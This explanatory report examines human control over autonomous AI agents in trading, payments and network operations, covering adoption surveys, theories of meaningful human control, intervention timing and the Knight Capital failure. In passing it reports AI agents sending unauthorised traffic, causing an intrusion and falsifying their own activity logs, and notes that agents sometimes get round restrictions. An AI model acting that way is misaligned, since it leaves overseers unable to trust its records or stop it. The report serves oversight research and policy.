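# Human control and accountability for autonomous AI agents in fast markets and networks

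## What do AI agents do in fast markets and networks?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and take actions towards a goal without a person approving each action. Someone might ask an agent to sell some shares, or to find and fix a fault in a company's servers. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can only produce text by itself. According to *Agentic AI for Financial Applications*, a survey from the asset manager Amundi, developers turn the model into an agent by adding tools it can call (such as a price feed or a brokerage account), memory, and standard protocols for exchanging messages with other software.

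Some AI agents work in fast domains, where actions take effect before a person can review each one. Stock exchanges are the familiar example, and computer networks are another. Banks and trading firms have run automated programs on exchanges for decades, under rules that regulators wrote with those programs in mind. As those programs did, AI agents raise the question of whether an identifiable person can still refuse or stop an action in time, and is accountable for it if they fail to.

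### From fixed rules to agents

If a fund manager wants to sell 100,000 shares in a company by the end of the day, offering them all at once would push the price down. Fund managers therefore usually use an execution algorithm, which splits the sale into many small orders. A common type is designed to match the day's volume-weighted average price, which is the total money spent on the shares that day divided by the number traded. If a tenth of the day's trading normally happens between two and three o'clock, the program sells a tenth of the holding in that hour. A programmer wrote all of its rules, and the same inputs produce the same orders.

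The programmer of a reinforcement-learning trader specifies a reward instead of selling rules. The reward is a number that the program should make as large as possible over the whole day, such as the money raised minus a penalty for any shares left at the close. In training, usually on simulated markets, the program tries many ways of selling and shifts towards those that earned more reward. The result is a policy, a mapping from the state of the market (price, time left, shares left) to an action. Nobody can read that policy as a list of rules, but the program can still only send orders of some size at some price.

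An AI agent takes instructions in ordinary words, such as "Sell these shares by the close and try not to move the price." The model then works out the steps. It might look up the price, read the company's news, choose an order size, send the order, check the result and continue. It might instead call an execution algorithm or write a new program to sell the shares. Nobody has listed in advance everything the agent may do, but its tools and permissions set the outer limit, so controlling those is a large part of controlling the agent.

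The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a body led by market firms, reviewed current practice in *AI in Trading* (2026). Some firms use AI for support work, such as turning a client's chat message into a trade ticket. Practitioners most often mention using AI to forecast prices or volumes for an ordinary algorithm that does the trading. Some trading logic also includes AI, for example in a router that picks which exchange gets each order. None of these uses makes the whole system an agent. FMSB was not aware of anyone using generative AI, which includes large language models, for direct trading at that point. The review drew on discussions with FMSB's own members, who have some interest in showing that existing controls suffice but also know better than outsiders which systems they use.

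### How an action takes effect

Each of the fund manager's small orders goes first to her firm's or her broker's trading system. Automatic checks there, called pre-trade controls, can block an order before it reaches the market, for example because it is too large or too far from the current price. FMSB stresses that these checks sit outside the AI, so they apply to an order whatever produced it. An order that passes goes to the exchange, where a matching engine pairs it with a buyer's order, normally by best price and then by time of arrival. The trade is made at that moment, but the shares and cash change hands later, usually within a day or two.

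When a customer buys online with a card, the merchant's payment processor sends a request over the card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank checks the account, looks for signs of fraud, may ask the cardholder to confirm on a phone, and approves or declines the purchase. This normally takes seconds, unless the cardholder is slow to respond. The money moves between the banks afterwards. If an agent does the buying, the bank also needs a way to tell whether the customer authorised the purchase.

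Software acts on a computer network by presenting a credential, such as a key or token that an administrator issued. The network's owner gives each credential a set of permissions, such as reading certain files or restarting a particular server. The receiving system checks the credential and its permissions at each request, then carries out or rejects the request, normally with no person involved. An agent that holds an administrator's credential can do whatever the administrator can do until the credential expires or someone revokes it.

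### The parties and the loop

Several parties are involved in the sale of those 100,000 shares. The model developer is the company that trained the AI model. The deployer is the firm or person that puts the agent to work and sets its task and permissions, here the fund management company. The user is the person who gives the instruction, here the fund manager. The counterparty is whoever buys the shares, and the venue is the exchange where the trade takes place. In an online purchase, the merchant is the counterparty. On a network, the agent may reach a machine whose owner never agreed to deal with it, and that owner is an affected party. One person can fill two roles. For example, a private investor who runs an agent from a laptop is both deployer and user.

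People in the field describe the human part in this with the image of a loop:

- **Human in the loop** means that a person must approve each action before it happens. If the agent splits the holding into 200 orders of 500 shares, the fund manager approves 200 times.
- **Human on the loop** means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The fund manager sees the orders go out on a screen and has a button that stops them.
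- **Full autonomy** means that nobody approves the actions and nobody is watching with the means to intervene. She gives the instruction in the morning and reads the result in the evening.

One common arrangement fits none of these categories neatly. The fund manager reads the agent's plan and approves it once, and the agent then sends all 200 orders. She has approved the task but not the individual actions, so on the strict definition she is not in the loop. She is on the loop only if she keeps watching. A firm could honestly report this arrangement as "human in the loop", so some of the survey responses that use the term may describe it.

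Requiring human approval for every action an AI agent takes is already losing support as a general solution. In her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) called a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic". Banks and insurers had questioned the idea in private months earlier. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants across three meetings in late 2025 wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails.

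A person can say no to the agent before it acts or while it is acting. Refusal is a decision that an action, or a class of actions, may not begin. For example, the fund manager might decline to give the sale to the agent, or her firm might allow the sale but block every order above 1,000 shares. Intervention means stopping or changing an action or an agent that is already running. Suppose that by two o'clock the agent has sold 40,000 shares and the price has dropped by five per cent. She halts the agent and cancels its open orders, which prevents a bad sale of the other 60,000 shares but does not reverse the sale of the first 40,000.

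To get those shares back, she would need reversal, which means undoing the effects of a completed action and is much harder. The buyers now own the shares and may have sold them to others. She can buy 40,000 shares at the market price at the time, but that is a second trade with its own cost. To undo the original trades, she would need the buyers' consent or a venue whose rules let it cancel them.

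### How far firms have deployed agents

The 2026 surveys seem to contradict one another unless one separates whether a firm uses agents at all from whether it lets them execute. An agent executes when it places the trade or makes the payment, rather than only researching and recommending.

Many finance firms use or plan to use AI agents, though estimates vary. *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, a Reuters report by Seers, cites a figure of 52% of finance firms from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc*, by Zhou, reports that 13% of financial institutions in Hong Kong have implemented agentic AI and another 56% plan to. Such figures count agents that draft internal memos as well as agents that trade.

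The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, published their survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) on 26 October. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that, of the firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents and 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Most of the agents supported decisions that people made and executed. Even including planned deployments, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to take actions such as executing trades or initiating payments, according to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

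Of the 196 firms that responded, only 105 completed the full survey from which the agent figures come, so 2% is about two firms. The firms reported on themselves, and the sample covers UK finance at large rather than trading firms specifically. Still, the gap between 80% and 2% is too wide to be sampling noise.

A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that works on security standards, had quite different results. According to CIO Dive, the group found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. The two surveys probably define autonomy differently. An agent that sorts support tickets without asking anyone has some autonomy, but few firms would call it broad.

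**Trading.** Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She was drawing on the FMSB's February review, so her statement describes practice around the turn of the year. Newer reports are consistent with it. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article relaying a Financial Times report of 13 November, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades by itself. A week later, traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while, though they have an interest in that view. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reports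 that nearly half of the firms in another survey have generative AI in production, again with little autonomy.

Investors also report using AI more for research than for execution. In a Barclays survey of 410 credit investors, research was the leading use, while 77% of hedge funds and 84% of long-only managers said AI played a limited role in trading and execution, according to Bloomberg's *AI Isn’t Replacing Credit Hedge Fund Traders Yet, Barclays Says*. Credit markets are slower and less electronic than equity markets, so those shares may be lower elsewhere. *82% of South African Investment Managers Use AI* reports that, among managers who said how they use AI, 90% use it for research and 2% for trading and execution. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, found some firms using AI in portfolio management and algorithmic trading, but its *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026)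 calls the uptake uneven. All three surveys ask about AI in general, so agents would account for only part of the use they found.

**Payments.** According to Breeden, consumers and merchants have so far mostly used agents to recommend purchases, with a person completing the transaction. Technology firms, payment systems and merchants are now working to automate that last step. *The Mills Review*, published by the FCA in July, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. The review describes a trend, which is compatible with the low level that the October survey found. Some firms are already testing. According to Legal 500, the FCA told a parliamentary committee in October that applications to its AI Lab and testing sandbox had risen by roughly half in a year and included several pilots of agentic payments.

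**Network operations.** Adoption is harder to measure here. Operations and IT account for around 31% of the AI deployments in the UK survey, but that figure covers every kind of AI system and much besides running networks. Lewis Silkin lists coding assistance among the jobs that firms are willing to give to agents, but a coding assistant that proposes a change to an engineer does not make the change itself. Adoption surveys also leave out agents used by attackers. Breeden's most immediate worry for financial stability is agents that find software vulnerabilities and chain them together, because attackers as well as defenders can use them.

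In the same survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, so the developer and the deployer are often different companies. Only 24% of firms said they understood such third-party systems in depth, according to 凤凰网, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A deployer may therefore be supervising an agent whose inner workings it knows mostly from its contract with the supplier.

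The clearest cases of agents that execute trades come from private investors. The brokerage Moomoo opened agentic trading to its customers in April 2026, and its US chief executive estimates that agents could carry out about 20% of its trading volume by the end of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*. The estimate covers one brokerage and comes from an executive selling the service, so it deserves some caution. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor in the same article, already uses an agent that searches options data for large trades, scores them, checks the best against his criteria and then buys. He says his account has grown from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months. At a bank, a trading desk and a separate risk function would oversee a program like that, but Ahrens relies on the criteria he wrote, whatever checks his broker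 applies, and his own attention when he is watching.

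## What must a person be able to do to be in control?

The standard is usually called "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. From 2013 the UK-based group Article 36 circulated papers arguing that international law should require meaningful human control over each individual attack. In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to two premises: that letting machines apply force with no human control at all is legally and ethically troubling, and that some forms of human control are too superficial to count. The standard example of superficial control is a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation.

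Many governments were more receptive to the phrase than to a ban. According to Abbink and colleagues, it left room for some autonomy in weapons, people without technical knowledge could understand it, and negotiators could use it without defining autonomy. The looseness that helped make the phrase popular also makes it hard to apply. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, found no universally accepted definition and noted that international humanitarian law did not yet contain the concept. A test for a trading desk has to draw on later work on the phrase by philosophers and governance researchers.

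### Tracking and tracing

The best-known attempt to answer this question is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. They start from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic may see every reason to help someone in the street and still be unable to leave the house, because the process behind their actions doesn't respond to those reasons. In a brainwashed person, the process isn't the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and they derive one condition for human control from each of the theory's two requirements.

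The first condition is tracking. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that if either had been different, its behaviour would have differed to match. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to changes in temperature but not in humidity. A record of good results does not prove tracking. The 2018 paper describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

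A selling agent could fail in the same way. Suppose it learned in calm markets that heavy trading means plenty of willing buyers, so it sells faster when volume rises. On most days this suits the fund manager, who wants to sell without pushing the price down. In a panic, though, volume is high because so many people are selling, and the agent speeds up when she has most reason to slow down. She could not have learned from months of good results that the agent was tracking volume rather than the availability of willing buyers.

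The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to steer at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, which creates what philosophers call a responsibility gap. A trading firm and its software supplier could easily end up in the same position, given that only 24% of firms in the UK survey said they understood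 third-party AI systems in depth.

Neither condition makes a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, which is part of why he is culpable.

### The power to say no

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control by what people can do. Identifiable people or institutions must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent, interrupt or constrain the action in time to change the outcome. They must also be accountable if they fail to act when they should. If nobody can undo the action, only preventing or constraining it beforehand counts as control.

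To detect a problem, a person must understand what a signal means as well as receive it. The paper cites an incident at OpenAI, where engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A challenge must reach the decision-maker before the action, because dissent logged afterwards is too late to change it. Warnings, audits and recommendations do not count as stopping an action. Accountability requires both answerability, which is the duty to explain and justify a decision, and the possibility of consequences such as correction or sanction. Naming a person in a record makes that person answerable, but there is no accountability if the record cannot lead to consequences.

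Rosenbacke and colleagues also separate technical control from institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should do so. For example, a switch that cancels all of an agent's open orders provides technical control, but whether the person on duty may use it without first phoning a director is a question of institutional control. The paper deals with institutional control and assumes that technical control exists, which is a large assumption because agents sometimes get round their restrictions.

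The authors want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or deploys the most advanced AI systems to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for having said yes?
2. Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

The paper's third question is meant for AI laboratories, but it is also relevant to fund managers. The paper illustrates it with a stock exchange that halts trading at a price level fixed in advance, because prices can move faster than people can think. The same question applies to agents that act faster than anyone can check.

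An answer has to contain four things, which a fund management company could supply for its selling agent roughly as follows:

- **A named owner**, meaning a person with defined authority and not a committee. Here it might be the head of trading, who allowed the agent onto the desk.
- **A date** on which the arrangement took effect or will do so.
- **A number** that someone else can measure, such as how many of the agent's plans people challenged and how many changed as a result.
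- **A stop** that someone has used, or has tested under independent observation, or an honest admission that neither has happened.

The last requirement is probably the most useful, because it is easy to check and hard to satisfy with a policy document. Numbers are easier to game, and the paper expects people to game them. It also warns against treating a high number of stops as a good sign, since it may reflect either alert supervision or poor controls upstream. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar demand from an engineering perspective, that records should show who controlled each part of a workflow, what evidence was available, and when intervention was possible.

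*Who Can Say No?* is a preprint, and three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. This is a reason for caution about its recommendation to keep decision records, but less so about its definition. The authors also concede that none of the governance theories they draw on shows that their measures will work.

### Three people who are not in control

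The two accounts seem to disagree about whether anyone must be able to intervene live. In the weapons debate, Asaro held that an operator has to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thought that commanders could keep control without this if they followed NATO's targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in time or space, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because commanders may not understand the weapons. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* also bases control mainly on how well the system's behaviour fits its controllers' reasons, and less on a direct operational link. By that standard, the fund manager could be in control of an agent she cannot stop, provided that she understands it and accepts responsibility for it, and that it would slow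 down by itself whenever her reasons called for that.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also count prevention as control, so the 2018 and 2026 accounts differ only on what should happen when something unforeseen occurs. The 2018 account requires the system to respond properly, while the 2026 account requires that a person be able to step in. A firm can check many of an execution algorithm's responses in advance but far fewer of an AI agent's, so the claim that the agent tracks the fund manager's reasons is partly a guess, and the ability to stop the agent matters more.

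A stop button does not guarantee control under either account. A trader might watch the selling agent with a stop button within reach but see only a running total of shares sold. If the total jumps, he cannot tell whether the agent has found a large buyer or is dumping shares into a falling market. He fails the 2026 definition at detection because he lacks the information. He also fails the tracing condition because he does not understand what the agent is doing, although someone else at the firm might meet it. An auditor who asked only whether the desk had a human on the loop would still pass him. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues more generally that involving a person guarantees little when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities.

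Suppose an engineer at the same firm notices that the agent is reading an out-of-date price feed. She knows what it will do next, but only the head of trading has permission to halt it. The accounts differ on whether she meets their conditions for control. As worded, the tracing condition requires only understanding, and the engineer may well understand both the agent and the fact that others could blame her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say elsewhere in their paper that tracing requires people who are capable of taking active steps to prevent bad outcomes, which would exclude her, but the formal condition omits this. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues address the omission with a separate property, that a person's responsibility should be commensurate with their ability and authority to control the system. If the firm wants the engineer to answer for the agent, it has to give her the power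 to stop it. Under the 2026 definition, she can detect the fault and perhaps challenge the decision to carry on, but she has no authority to stop the agent. The 2026 paper contrasts this with Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory and nobody may punish them for it.

The engineer's message reaches the head of trading. He has the information and authority to stop the agent, but his bonus depends on finishing the sale today, so he lets it run. He understands the agent and knows that people will blame him, which satisfies the tracing condition. The agent's behavior also matches what he wants and his reasons for wanting it, so on one reading it satisfies the tracking condition too, as a weapon does when the commander orders an unlawful attack. The philosopher Veluwenkamp has argued that a system must track the reasons that really count for or against an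 action, regardless of what motivates the person in charge. On that reading, an agent that protects the head of trading's bonus at the clients' expense fails the tracking condition.

In Rosenbacke and colleagues' view, the manager lacks independence, and the remedy is partly to hold him accountable by naming him in the record as the person who overrode a warning. Harsher personal penalties might backfire. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients, and a manager penalized for every loss might halt the agent whenever the price dipped. They would therefore judge his decision by the information he had and how he dealt with the warning, not by whether the sale lost money. They admit that this only partly solves the problem. Someone outside the firm may also need the power to stop the agent.

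The 2026 definition is the easier of the two for a firm or regulator to check. An auditor can look up who has permission to halt the agent, what their pay depends on, and when they last tested the stop. Tracking is harder to check because it concerns what the agent would do in situations that have mostly not arisen. But a firm could pass every institutional check with an agent that constantly needs stopping, and testing for tracking would reveal this.

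### Between stopping and letting it run

Other work from 2026 concerns the technical half, especially what a person can do to an agent that is already running. *The Law of Stop (2026)*, a legal article, places the hardest cases among highly autonomous systems, which a human oversees only occasionally, if at all.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. It recommends that developers place these mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning and provide graded steps, from slowing the agent down to terminating it. Deployers should decide when to use each step. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for undoing its effects where necessary.

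The fund manager could meet most of this definition except for reversal, since she cannot simply take back shares that the agent has sold. If control required the ability to reverse actions at any point, hardly anyone who trades on an exchange would be in control, with or without AI. It seems better to ask about reversal separately and to demand more prevention when an action can't be reversed, as Rosenbacke and colleagues do.

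Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that an emergency stop alone gives people a poor choice between shutting a system down and letting it run. Restarting can be slow and costly, so they tend to let a faulty process continue. They can also make the opposite error and leave a useful system off. Automatic braking in trucks, for example, can react wrongly when cars pull in from a slip road, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a third option, a temporary intervention after which the system resumes its work.

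Herrmann sorts such interventions into six levels by the mental effort they take. At the lowest level, a person pauses the system. At the next three levels, the person takes over for a while, changes data or thresholds for the case at hand, or experiments to see how the system reacts. At the fifth level, they change the rules for a type of future case, and at the sixth they also manage side effects on other processes. The fund manager might pause the agent for ten minutes, sell by hand for an hour, or lower its maximum order size for the afternoon. If she has to make the same correction every day, Herrmann would say the agent needs to be permanently reconfigured.

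He derived the levels by analysis and did not test them on users. His examples, such as parking cars and warehouse orders, also leave people more time than a market does. The more refined interventions take more thought, and someone watching a price collapse has little time for it. In a fast domain, these interventions are probably most useful after a crude pause has given the person time to think.

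### One grave decision or a million small ones

One might object that a standard for single grave decisions does not fit the stream of small ones in markets and networks. Article 36 wanted control over each attack, and a person could conceivably weigh up each target. But a selling agent sends 200 orders in a day, and a group of agents on a network may make millions of requests, nearly all of them trivial. If control means that someone can detect, challenge and stop every order or request, then nobody is in control in a fast domain.

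Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that reviewing each action defeats the purpose of having an agent, and that reviewing the overall pattern comes too late to prevent harms that only become visible afterwards. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one step, while an operator who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If the agent asks for approval only after it has done something irreversible, it is just notifying the person, who can no longer prevent the action.

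An example from Baum and colleagues suggests that case-by-case review would fail even if people had time for it. The head of a research group lets an agent manage her correspondence. It declines meetings, each time for a good reason, such as a slot already taken. Over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students asking for supervision, because their requests tend to come at short notice. She would reject that pattern if she saw it, even though she might well have approved each refusal on its own.

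Their reply to the objection is that control can attach to a whole class of actions. Before the agent starts, the person sets what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. For the fund manager's sale it might look like this:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Sell 100,000 shares by the close |
| Boundaries | No order above 1,000 shares, and only on two named exchanges |
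| Considerations | Avoid moving the price, and do not favour one client over another |
| Escalation triggers | Pause and call her if the price falls by 2%, or if half the shares have gone before noon |

The person overseeing the agent doesn't review individual orders while it runs, unless a trigger brings her back in. Afterwards she inspects the whole day's selling and revises the agenda. The agenda bears on the tracking condition because it is meant to give the agent distal reasons in a form it can follow. Baum and colleagues distinguish distal reasons, which are broader plans and values, from proximal reasons, which bear on a single step. A self-driving car may respond well to every reason to brake or change lane and still fail to track its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A person who steps in along the way can do something similar to revising the agenda at Herrmann's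 fifth level, by changing the rules for a type of future case.

The agenda must bind the agent through its training, limits inside its software, or outside barriers such as a restricted network. Otherwise, it is just a statement of intent. People must also be able to read the record, so a million justifications in a format that only machines can process would not be enough. Changes to the agenda must take effect promptly. If developers cannot yet meet these conditions for a high-risk agent, Baum and colleagues would postpone its deployment. Something other than the agent should also produce the record, because agents in the OpenAI incident falsified their own activity logs, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

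The reply works well for harms that someone can name in advance. A cap of 1,000 shares, for example, applies to every order, however many there are. The reply works less well for patterns nobody anticipated. The head of the research group finds out about the students by inspecting a week of refusals, so the inspection helps only later students. In a market, the first bad pattern may be the expensive one. The proposal is also untested, since the paper is a philosophical argument and contains no trial.

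Much also depends on how broad the class of actions is. A person who approves a class as broad as "trade as you think best" has hardly any idea what she is allowing. One reasonable test is whether she could describe the worst thing the agent might do within its limits and would accept having to answer for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have firms record such standing instructions in a register, each with a named owner and an expiry date. They also regard letting a system act faster than people can respond as a decision that gives away control. They would treat it like a decision that nobody can undo, so either two people approve it before the agent starts or the firm does not run the agent.

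## How much time is there to intervene?

A person who wants to stop an agent that is already running needs time to detect the problem, time to decide what to do, and time for the stop to work. She prevents the harm only if

> time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until nobody can undo the effect

An administrator whose agent deletes the wrong files may have 30 days to restore them, if the system keeps deleted files that long. The fund manager has almost no time to cancel a single order, because the exchange may match it immediately.

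With a stream of orders, she will always be too late for the first few. What matters then is how much gets through before the stop, or the exposure:

> exposure = rate of action × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose a fault makes an agent send 200 orders a second, each worth $5,000, or $1 million a second in total. An alert reaches the person on duty after 5 seconds, she takes 30 seconds to decide, and her stop command takes effect 1 second later. By then the agent has sent 7,200 orders worth $36 million. An automatic cap of $2 million would have stopped it after 2 seconds and 400 orders.

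The formula also gives a deadline for intervening. At this rate, a firm that can bear no more than $10 million of mistaken orders has ten seconds to stop them, which is too short for a person who needs half a minute to decide. The loss is usually much smaller than the exposure because the firm can sell back what it bought, though perhaps at a worse price.

### What each remedy changes

Here is the same invented agent with one remedy at a time:

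| Remedy | What it changes | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $36 million |
| Alert after 1 second instead of 5 | Time to detect | $32 million |
| Permission to stop first and investigate later, so that deciding takes 5 seconds | Time to decide | $11 million |
| A stop that works instantly | Time to stop | $35 million |
| A limit of 20 orders a second | Rate of action | $3.6 million |
| An automatic cap of $2 million | Replaces the live decision | $2 million |
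| A one-minute hold, during which the firm can cancel any order | Time until nobody can undo the effect | None |

A faster stop button saves only $1 million here, because the person spends most of the 36 seconds deciding. Giving the person permission to stop first saves $25 million and probably costs little. The cap saves even more, but it would also block a good sale worth $3 million, and a firm that keeps hitting its cap will be tempted to raise it.

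Giving the decision to another AI agent may not make it faster. *Agentic RDZ* (2026) reports a test on radio equipment in which agents had to respond to interference. They took a median of about 74 seconds to diagnose the problem, choose a remedy and check that it had worked, which is about twice as long as the imaginary person above. An automatic reflex, which applied a protective action worked out in advance, needed 0.14 milliseconds of computation, although its sensing cycle took a tenth of a second. The researchers ran only ten trials, and results for radio interference may not apply to trading.

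Part of the agents' task was to work out what was wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats understanding as a separate step between detecting and deciding, but adds that intervention can begin before the explanation is complete. A warning sign can trigger an automatic limit or a precautionary shutdown while people are still looking for the cause.

Unlike the other remedies, which make the person faster, the one-minute hold gives her more time. Few traders would accept it, because the price could move before their orders reached the market, but a bank could hold an unusual payment for that long. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take consequential and irreversible actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for a confirmation prompt before such actions, and for undo functions where technically feasible.

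An action waiting for confirmation has no effect yet, so the person can take as long as she likes to decide. But the agent's work waits too, and a firm may respond by requiring fewer confirmations. *AI Agents Under EU Law* therefore proposes software that traces which planned actions depend on the one in question, holds only those, and lets the rest continue. Once the person decides, the software checks the held actions against current data before carrying them out. If the fund manager doubted the price feed for one company, for example, her agent could keep selling shares in another. Separating actions this way is difficult in a market because two orders that share no data can still affect the same price.

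### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in an ordinary trading program that involved no AI agent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the events in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight's order router, which ran on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight began installing new code on the servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used to count the shares traded and stop once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested the function.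 The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with that setting reached the missed server, it kept sending small orders to the market long after it had filled the customers' orders.

Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that referred to the router and to an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Knight had almost an hour and a half to hold the router back before it made a bad trade.

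At the open, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected the limit to any automatic control, so the limit did not block orders. The monitoring screen neither showed the limit nor raised an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which source a position had come from. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept running. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

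In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. The loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute, though the total also depended on the prices at which Knight closed the positions.

The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that pace, a working $2 million cap would have stopped the router in less than a second. Growth was probably slower before the failed fix, but even at a tenth of the average pace, the cap would have stopped the router in about eight seconds.

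Knight's staff therefore had minutes to intervene, or more than two hours if counted from the first e-mail. They noticed the growing position at the open and could probably have disconnected the router quickly, but they spent most of the delay trying to identify the cause first. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting the router by mistake would have held up many customers' orders, since it handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

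*Illusion of Control*, a conceptual paper on generative AI in finance, uses Knight as an example of why human intervention fails in high-speed trading, and proposes automatic limits instead. The case is good evidence for automatic limits but weaker evidence that people are too slow, because a standing rule to disconnect any system that far exceeds its limit for unknown reasons would probably have let a person prevent most of the damage. According to *The Law of Stop*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion in July 2026 without knowing where it came from. OpenAI later traced it to its own agents.

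People may also fail to act even when the danger is obvious and anyone is allowed to press the button. *The Law of Stop* describes a man who fell at the bottom of a station escalator in Massachusetts in February 2026, with his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

The same article looks at 1,213 incidents of AI harm and finds no stop in roughly 80% of them. The share is probably lower for AI faults in general, because a fault that someone stops early may never do enough harm to be included in such a collection. The figure is also approximate because two language models coded the incidents. When a stop was possible but nobody made one, the reason in incidents involving agents was usually a lack of technical means. Knight apparently had the means but no rule for using them.

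### Price moves faster than human reaction

Some price moves are over before anyone can react. In the best-known study of them, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson and colleagues searched US share-trading data for a pattern defined by the data firm Nanex, in which the price moves at least ten times in the same direction without turning back and changes by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such events between 2006 and 2011, as Golub, Keane and Poon report in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). Johnson and colleagues took them as evidence that markets had moved from a mixed phase of humans and machines to an all-machine phase, in which trading programs might be triggering one another's trades.

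In October 2008, the price of Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% over 58 trades in less than 400 milliseconds, then recovered immediately. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 such events from four very volatile months. The average event consisted of about 19 trades and lasted 413 milliseconds, which is too short for anyone to read an alert and respond to it. These events continued after the financial crisis, and *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* puts them at about a dozen a day in the US stock market in 2017.

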